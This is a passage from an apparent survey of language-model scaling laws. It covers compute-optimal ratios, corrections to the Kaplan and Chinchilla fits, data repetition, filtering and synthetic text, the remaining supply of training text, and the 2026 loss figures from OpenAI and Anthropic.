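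The same simulation helps explain why the two studies reported different exponents for the compute law. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 for the loss above the floor, while the 2020 study reported 0.057 for the total loss, before its correction for batch size. Fitting a power law with no floor to the simulated small models gave 0.066 to 0.069, close to the 2020 figure.

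Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, in over 900 runs. They first reproduced the 2020 exponent of 0.88, the value before the batch-size correction, and then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
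|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the final layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the model's internal representation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This takes a lot of computation, unlike looking up an embedding, but Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute estimates. They therefore understated the compute for the larger models by roughly 10% and for the smallest by roughly 90%.

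*Warmup* is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 study it lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for models of every size. By the 20-to-1 rule, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so its best stopping point would fall early in the warmup. Because small models needed extra text to get through this phase, the best amount of data grew only slowly with compute, which made the best model size appear to grow faster. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

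Batch size caused a similar problem. At about half a million tokens per batch, those 200 million tokens allow fewer than 400 updates, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and a setting of the AdamW optimizer separately for each model size. Their final law, extrapolated to Chinchilla's training compute, gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

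This test gave little support to the learning-rate explanation. Matching the decay to each run changed the exponent by only about 0.03, and the final result used a constant learning rate. Decay lowers the loss considerably, so it is still worth using, but it has little effect on how the best model size grows with compute.

The two explanations overlap, since the final layer is about as large as the embedding table. Porian and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it comes from real training runs at about the scale of the 2020 study, whereas most of Pearce and Song's comes from simulation. But neither study trained models close to Chinchilla's size. All of these faults matter less as models grow, so a study of larger models would have avoided much of the error.

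Worryingly, the faulty power law for model size fit at least as well as the corrected one. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 set-up, its R² was 0.998 on one collection of text and 0.999 on the other. The problem was also hard to see in the loss, because two errors nearly cancelled. The long warmup and large batches made the loss too high at small budgets, while leaving out the final layer made the compute look too low. As a result, the original and corrected curves of loss against compute almost coincide. Between 2020 and 2022, developers therefore had a broadly correct law for how loss falls with compute, but their law for dividing that compute between model size and data was wrong.

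### The re-fit of the joint law

The 2022 study also had an error. Its joint law put the best ratio of text to parameters far higher than its other two methods did, and in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated why. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a published chart, converting the position and colour of each point into a model size, an amount of compute and a loss. This recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They excluded five outliers, all models trained on very little text for their size, and fitted the same formula to the rest.

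| | Published in 2022 | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best model size grows as | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Best model for Gopher's budget | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

The last row is calculated from the formulas for N and D above. The corrected law gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with the results of the other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published version gives about 70, according to Besiroglu and colleagues.

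The first clue was the narrow range that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the exponent of the best model size, 0.454 to 0.455. The re-fit had a range about 50 times as wide, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range as narrow as the original would take around 600,000 training runs. A lead author on the 2022 study later confirmed the cause. The fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early each time the team re-ran the fit to measure its uncertainty, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values.

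The paper made the problem worse by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical run on 100 billion tokens. The re-fit is also uncertain, especially in B, which has a standard error of about 1,300. The exponents are much better known, with standard errors of about 0.02.

The correction slightly weakens the case against Gopher. The published constants implied that no increase in size could have lowered Gopher's loss to Chinchilla's. With the corrected constants, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap less than half the original, and a model with about 2 trillion parameters could have matched Chinchilla using only Gopher's text. That model would have needed about eight times Gopher's compute, so using more data would still have taken far less compute.

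Other groups have since supported the main result. Besiroglu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Anil and colleagues that also found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the analysis with various changes to its method and inputs, and concluded that the original guidance is robust.

### Larger tests and other ratios

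Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticize both original studies for not checking their fitted laws on larger runs. This is a little harsh on Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla to test their prediction at a larger scale. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues credit the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek with making such a check in 2024. DeepSeek first fitted laws for the best batch size and learning rate, then used equal-compute curves to find the best model size, and tested its predictions at larger scales. It measured model size in FLOPs per token instead of parameters, but Pearce and Song list it among the studies that leave embeddings out, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

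Meta extrapolated much further for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company fitted equal-compute curves at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and extended them to 3.8 × 10²⁵, a factor of 3,800. The predicted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. The curves became flatter around their minimums as the budget grew, so Meta judged that small changes in the split would hardly matter and chose 405 billion parameters. Its forecast of the finished model's score on a science benchmark was only slightly too low. This is better evidence for the performance prediction than for the choice of split, because Meta trained only one model at this scale, and on a flat curve somewhat different sizes would have scored similarly.

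The best ratio may also depend on the quality of the text, though this is not well established. DeepSeek found an exponent close to 0.5 on its main collection but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, and attributed the difference to OpenWebText2's higher quality, which would favour larger models. At 0.578, the best number of tokens per parameter falls by about two-thirds for every thousandfold increase in compute. But Porian and colleagues measured 0.52 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens.

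Changing the type of model or data can have larger effects on the best ratio. Diffusion language models learn to fill in masked tokens throughout a passage instead of predicting the next one. For a budget of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, or 80 tokens per parameter. For models trained on chemical structures, *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) found that the best size grew from 2.5 million parameters at 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to 700 million at 10¹⁹. Those figures imply about 80 tokens per parameter at the low end and only 3 or 4 at the high end. Even so, training every model on 20 tokens per parameter kept the loss within 1% of the best. A wrong ratio can do quite well over a limited range, so developers may lose little by using it, but this also makes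 the right ratio harder to establish.

### Training past the optimum

Training on twenty tokens per parameter minimizes the loss for a fixed training budget, but a developer also has to pay for running the model. A model with N parameters takes 6N FLOPs per token to train and 2N to run, so a smaller model needs less compute each time someone uses it. According to the corrected joint law, a model half the optimal size for training compute can reach the same loss with about 2.5 times the text. Training then takes about 26% more compute, and answering queries takes half as much. But a model a quarter of the optimal size needs about 18 times the text and 4.5 times the training compute.

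Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model that reaches a chosen loss at the lowest lifetime cost,

6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_use

where D_use is the number of tokens the model will process for its users. In one example, a developer plans a model with 13 billion parameters that will process 2 trillion tokens in use. A 7-billion-parameter model of the same quality saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs in use and needs about 0.7 × 10²² more for training, so the total falls by 17%. For a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens, the better choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the text, and saves 28%. If use is light compared with training, the ordinary optimum hardly changes.

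These savings are approximate because Sardana and colleagues used the published constants from 2022, and because a developer has to guess the demand for a model before training it. But heavy use favors smaller models trained on more data whatever the exact constants are, and this matches what developers do. Meta trained the Llama 3 family on about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. Sampling many answers to each question also adds to a model's use, which strengthens the case for small models.

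Such ratios are far outside the range of the original experiments, most of which had fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000. The loss and the error on a broad set of benchmarks both kept falling throughout. They found no sign of a critical size below which a model can never match a larger one, however much text it is trained on. The joint law does imply such a size, because more text cannot reduce the size term. With the corrected constants, it is about a seventh of the best size.

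When Sardana and colleagues fitted the joint law only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of much longer training. Adding the longer runs changed the fitted values substantially, raising α from 0.08 to 0.18 and the floor from 0.17 to 1.45. None of the fits described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well. A developer who plans to train a small model on thousands of tokens per parameter needs test runs at similar ratios, because a law fitted near the optimum is likely to overestimate the gains from extra data.

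## Repeated, filtered and synthetic data

In the joint law for model size and fresh text, D stands for both the number of tokens a model processes in training and the number of unique tokens in its training data, which are equal only if the model trains on the data once. Bryant and Liu point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) that the fitted constants also depend on the source of the text. A developer who repeats text, filters it more strictly or adds text written by a model can't assume that the law still applies.

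### The falling value of repeated text

Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra passes over them, so that a model making four passes (or *epochs*) has R = 3. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, kept the joint law but replaced D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R* is a fitted constant of about 15. When R is small, D′ is almost the same as the number of tokens processed. As R grows, D′ approaches a limit of about 16 times the amount of unique text. The values below are calculated from the formula.

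| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 36% |

A similar formula discounts any parameters beyond the best number for the unique text.

The team trained over 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 passes. The main experiments used C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Some sets of runs had the same model size and total tokens and differed only in how much of the text was unique. In one set, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four passes. Further passes kept helping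 until about the sixteenth, after which the benefit shrank quickly.

### When extra passes do harm

An extra pass over the training data can raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through some of their runs, such as those with 44 passes. Their 2023 formula doesn't allow for such a rise, and it badly underestimated the final loss of these models.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for overfitting instead:

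L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + P × R × N / U

D counts every token processed, including repeats. A repeated token lowers the data term as much as a fresh one, but it also adds to the penalty, which is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Their runs covered 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 passes, and gave a P of about 0.023. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. A version with four fitted constants in the penalty reached 99%. Its penalty grows as R^1.7, so each pass adds more to the penalty than the one before.

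The penalty helps explain why four passes seemed to do almost no harm. A model that processes 20 tokens per parameter in four passes has 5 unique tokens per parameter and a penalty of about 0.014. With 16 passes, it has only 1.25 unique tokens per parameter and a penalty of about 0.28.

The fitted value of R* varies with the set-up. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the 2023 data formula to their own runs and got an R* of 7.8. They got 14 with a different training setting and 24 on the published runs from 2023, or 39 when they also included the discount for excess parameters. The limit on what repetition can add therefore ranges from about 9 to 40 times the unique text.

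The two studies also disagree about how to spend extra compute when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing passes over the data slightly faster than model size. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and, beyond a certain budget, fewer passes. They trace the difference to the constants in the joint law, which the 2023 study took from the Chinchilla experiments instead of fitting them to its own runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among its single-pass runs, while re-fitted constants explained 99% and reversed the advice.

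Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

This is good evidence at that scale, but Muennighoff and colleagues had already run a test with over 400 times the compute and 25 billion unique tokens. In that test, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommended reached a lower loss. The re-fit changes the formula but not that result, so the best way to split compute between model size and training length remains uncertain for large runs on repeated text.

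### Why the safe number of passes varies

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text directly with the same amount of fresh text. Their main set of runs had 23 to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and up to 16 passes. The extra loss from repetition was about

0.0203 × (R × N / U)^1.07

in bits per byte, a measure of loss that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. The expression in brackets is the same one that Lovelace and colleagues used in their penalty. Doubling the model's size or halving the unique text therefore roughly doubles the cost of a given number of passes.

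Chai and Xiong also measured when the average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one. This happened after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With R* at 15, the 2023 formula gives about 25 passes. Part of the gap may arise because they trained without any of the usual protections against overfitting.

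Their results also explain why only some studies find that larger models tolerate less repetition. When every model had the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A developer can therefore use a small test model to choose the number of passes for a large one only if the large one gets proportionally more unique text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al., 2026) reaches a related conclusion by analyzing linear regression, where the number of passes that are nearly as useful as new data depends on the size and distribution of the data.

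The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong found that 12 passes over web text still gave a lower loss than one pass, while 12 passes over code gave a clearly higher loss. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated mathematics text could largely replace fresh text, but that repeating Wikipedia heavily was much worse than using fresh articles.

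The order of repeats can matter even more. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass through the data, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Developers often repeat only part of their data. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that this did the most harm when a moderately sized portion was repeated many times. Repeating a large portion a few times or a tiny portion very many times did less harm.

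### Fixed data and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss can go when the amount of text is fixed but compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

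The remedy was much stronger *weight decay*, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so limits memorization. The best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With the number of passes and the learning rate tuned as well, loss fell steadily with size:

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. They lowered the loss further with *ensembles*, groups of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged.

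| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Text the ordinary method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 times as much |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.2 times as much |

The 5.2 figure is uncertain because it assumes an infinite number of infinitely large models, and because the team got it by fitting curves to the estimated floors of other curves, using only four model sizes. The best ensemble they trained, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text, which is still a large gain.

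They repeated the analysis with up to 1.6 billion tokens. All three methods gave an exponent of 0.23 or 0.24 for data and a floor between 1.89 and 1.96. If that holds at larger scales, a better training method has the same effect as multiplying the available text by a fixed factor, without changing the exponent. Lovelace and colleagues found a similar benefit from stronger weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant P in their formula by about 70%. The stronger setting raised the loss of models trained for only one pass over their text, so it helps only when text is scarce.

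### Competing formulas

Bryant and Liu proposed a formula that covers both fresh and repeated data:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a / N^α + b / D^β + c × N^γ / U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The terms of h represent insufficient model size, insufficient training, and overfitting. When h is small and there is plenty of unique text, the formula reduces to the joint law. The overfitting term does not depend on the number of passes, unlike the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, because Bryant and Liu fit the lowest loss that a model reaches during training.

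Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine sets of runs, four of their own and five from published studies of language models. Each test held out about a tenth of the runs, either those that used the most compute or those with the most unique data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. On the repeated-data runs from 2023, its typical error for the models that used the most compute was about 6%, compared with 8% for the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues and 9% for the Chinchilla formula. Even the best formula was far less accurate on this repeated text than on the fresh text of the Chinchilla runs, where its error was 0.8%. Bryant and Liu's own experiments were tiny, using about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs altogether.

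Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a different problem with the joint law. Its size and data terms are separate, so extra text should lower the loss by the same amount for every model. In their runs, which had up to 1.4 billion parameters and well-tuned weight decay, larger models gained more from extra unique text. They proposed

L = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

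where ρ controls how sharply the limit on performance shifts from model size to data. They fitted it to runs with 100 to 300 million unique tokens and predicted the results at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the joint law. That is an extrapolation of only a third, so it is a mild test. No formula for repeated text has yet become standard in the way that the joint law has for fresh text.

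### Filtering and the quality of text

Filtering also changes the fitted law. Lovelace and colleagues ran the same experiments on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and on FineWeb-Edu, a much more strictly filtered version.

| | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.84 | 1.69 |
| Exponent for size, α | 0.300 | 0.362 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.427 | 0.459 |

Filtered text may be easier to predict, so the lower floor doesn't necessarily mean a better model. The change in exponents matters more because it alters the expected return from a larger run. It hardly alters the best split between parameters and training tokens at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where both sets of constants give a model with a little over 400 million parameters and about 9 tokens per parameter.

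*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed in theory that, with a good enough ranking of training examples, error can fall faster than a power law as the selected dataset grows. Careful selection could therefore change the shape of a scaling curve as well as shift it. The paper's experiments were on image classification. It was best to keep the hard examples when data was plentiful and the easy ones when it was scarce.

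The best filter also depends on compute. A strict filter leaves less data, so a long run has to repeat it more often. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that strict filtering was best for short runs and looser filtering for long ones in models trained on images and captions. Muennighoff and colleagues tested two filters on language models that each processed 84 billion tokens. Keeping the quarter of the text that another model predicted best improved benchmark scores, even though the model then processed it almost twice. Removing documents with duplicated passages left 21 billion tokens, which the model processed four times, and did not improve scores. They also found that computer code could replace up to half of the text without lowering scores on language tasks.

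### Six years of better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much better data has contributed compared with better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, including its architecture and optimizer, and a public collection of text. They trained combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs per model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. Losses on different text aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

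At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, using the newer data was equivalent to using 12.0 times the compute, and using the newer recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 51% a year from data and 24% from recipes. The two effects were mostly independent, and their sum explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Crossing recipes with datasets is a good design, but the result may not hold for large models such as the largest Llama 3, which Meta trained with nearly four million times as much compute. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from filtering because poor text uses up their limited capacity. They also argue that newer recipes are valuable mainly because they make very large runs possible, which a test on small models can't measure.

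The experiment also doesn't test what happens when good text runs short. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 collection contains. The 12.0 figure is therefore best read as the value of better text when it is plentiful.

### Text written by models

*Synthetic* text, meaning text generated by a model or program, could relieve a shortage of training text. The main danger is *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Each generation misses some of the rarer patterns in its training text, and these losses build up if model output replaces human text.

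Mixing original and generated text can avoid this. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on both. The new model did much better than the first and roughly matched the loss of 3.43 that they estimated for an infinitely large single model. Text generated by an ensemble of eight models worked even better. A single small model trained on that text and the original reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original alone. The generated text contained no outside information, so the gain must have come from making better use of the original.

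Laws for synthetic text are at an early stage. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied repeats and paraphrases together, using models with 14 to 600 million parameters, up to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion derived ones. Their approach replaces D in the joint law with

U + η × (D − U)

where η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. They did not count the compute needed to write the paraphrases, so the law measures savings in text better than savings in total cost. For repeated text, they inferred that η falls as the number of tokens per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong measured the opposite. Chai and Xiong attribute this to inferring η from a fitted curve, because where the curve is flat, a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in η.

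Synthetic data can help even when it doesn't resemble language. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models on artificial non-language data before ordinary pretraining. At 3 billion parameters, this saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary text. The benefit shrank only when the later training text contained no web pages.

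### How much text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training runs to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. An earlier forecast, cited by Muennighoff and colleagues, predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, but training sets kept growing. These forecasts depend heavily on which text is considered good enough to use.

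Kim and colleagues cite growth of about 3% a year for web text, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. If model size and data each grow as the square root of compute, the amount of text needed doubles every year. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 50 trillion tokens. With yearly doubling, a run would need 300 trillion about two and a half years later, around 2029. It would reach that point sooner if developers trained small models on far more data than the compute-optimal ratio calls for.

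Training data is already scarce for many languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one large web collection leaves only around 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with just 5 million parameters.

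## Prediction loss in the largest models, 2023 to 2026

Most of the evidence for the pretraining laws comes from models much smaller than the ones companies sell. Testing a law at the largest scales requires both a forecast fitted to small training runs and the final loss of a very large run, and developers have published both in only a few cases. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses over time, but not the compute used to reach them.

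### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI fitted the usual power law in compute, with a floor on the loss, to models trained with the same methods using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run, and the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

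OpenAI's forecast extrapolated across at least four orders of magnitude, slightly farther than Meta's forecast for Llama 3. It is strong evidence that the law can predict the loss of larger runs. But OpenAI did not disclose the exponent, the floor, the model's size or its compute, so other groups cannot replicate the result or check whether the fitted values are stable. OpenAI also published the forecast only after the run had finished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made other forecasts that missed.

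### Whether pretraining stalled

In late 2024 and 2025, many people concluded that pretraining had stopped producing improvements. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning to methods such as longer reasoning at test time, amid growing evidence that the "pretraining paradigm" might be "hitting a wall".

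In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord accepted the power laws but argued that they describe very poor returns. With the 2020 compute exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times (2²⁰) as much compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he considered what would follow if developers shifted from scaling pretraining to scaling test-time compute.

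Evidence that the law had failed would be a much larger model whose loss was well above the forecast. Disappointment with a new model isn't evidence of this, because the law predicts small gains and users judge models by what they can do. A pause in scaling isn't either, because the law predicts that loss will stay the same if compute does, unless methods or data improve.

The public evidence fits a pause in scaling better than a failure of the scaling law. The forecast in *Universal scaling law* came within 0.3% of the final loss of Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, so at least one very large recent model followed the law closely. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it "basically common knowledge" that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before early 2026. Such a failure could have many practical causes unrelated to the law, such as unstable training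 or a shortage of chips.

### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that was held out of training. Base models have finished pretraining but not yet gone through reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, presents the losses as a first step towards a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards.

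GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. The corresponding perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and less than 2.3. OpenAI had used this kind of test before. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI tracked GPT-4.5 by its loss on held-out internal code, because public benchmark questions often end up in training data.

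Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The fit has to estimate two slopes, a starting level and a breakpoint from only 13 models.

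A straight line also fits the years before 2026 poorly. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, nearly as much as the fitted line falls in four years. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5. Some of the fall in 2026 therefore brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a bigger model.

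Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the chart as confirming that pretraining never plateaued. This is right about 2026, and the GPT-4.5 result suggests that a larger model could still lower the loss in 2025. But most of OpenAI's releases between 2023 and 2025 barely lowered it, so outside observers who saw a stall had noticed a real slowdown.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

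One explanation is that delayed work arrived all at once. gw cites a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of research. If OpenAI had also been unable to scale up pretraining during those years, it would have had plenty of unused compute once it solved the problem. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for another, bigger one. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

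This account combines resumed scaling with better methods, which have different implications for the scaling law. More compute moves a developer along an existing curve of loss against compute, while a better method moves it to a lower curve. Because both make loss fall faster over time, plotting loss against release date cannot distinguish them.

AI systems may also have sped up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of this, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.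 Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

Even on METR's estimate, AI assistance seems too small to explain OpenAI's figures on its own, though it could be one cause among several. If research produced better methods twice as fast, the part of the fall that comes from methods would double, well short of a sevenfold increase. The estimate also concerns a different company and measures capabilities instead of loss.

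Finally, the measurement may have changed. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, with about twice as many entries in its vocabulary, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, a difference equal to more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change could therefore have hidden real improvement in 2024 and 2025, making the 2026 fall look more sudden than it was. It couldn't have caused that fall unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

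Ord also suspects that the shape of the chart comes from the measurement. The same post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. OpenAI may also have trained its newer models on a larger share of code, which would lower the loss on code more than the loss on other text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a developer could switch to a training objective other than predicting the next token, such as predicting several tokens at once. The loss would then no longer fairly measure what the model had learned.

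The most likely main explanation is a combination of delayed research and renewed scaling, which fits both the long flat period and the timing of the fall. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the compute and tokenizer used for each model.

### Anthropic's figures

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its models' prediction losses in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

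According to METR's reading of the new curve, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may come partly from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. If so, OpenAI's sharp break partly reflects how little its base models had improved before, and a similar break would not necessarily appear at every company.

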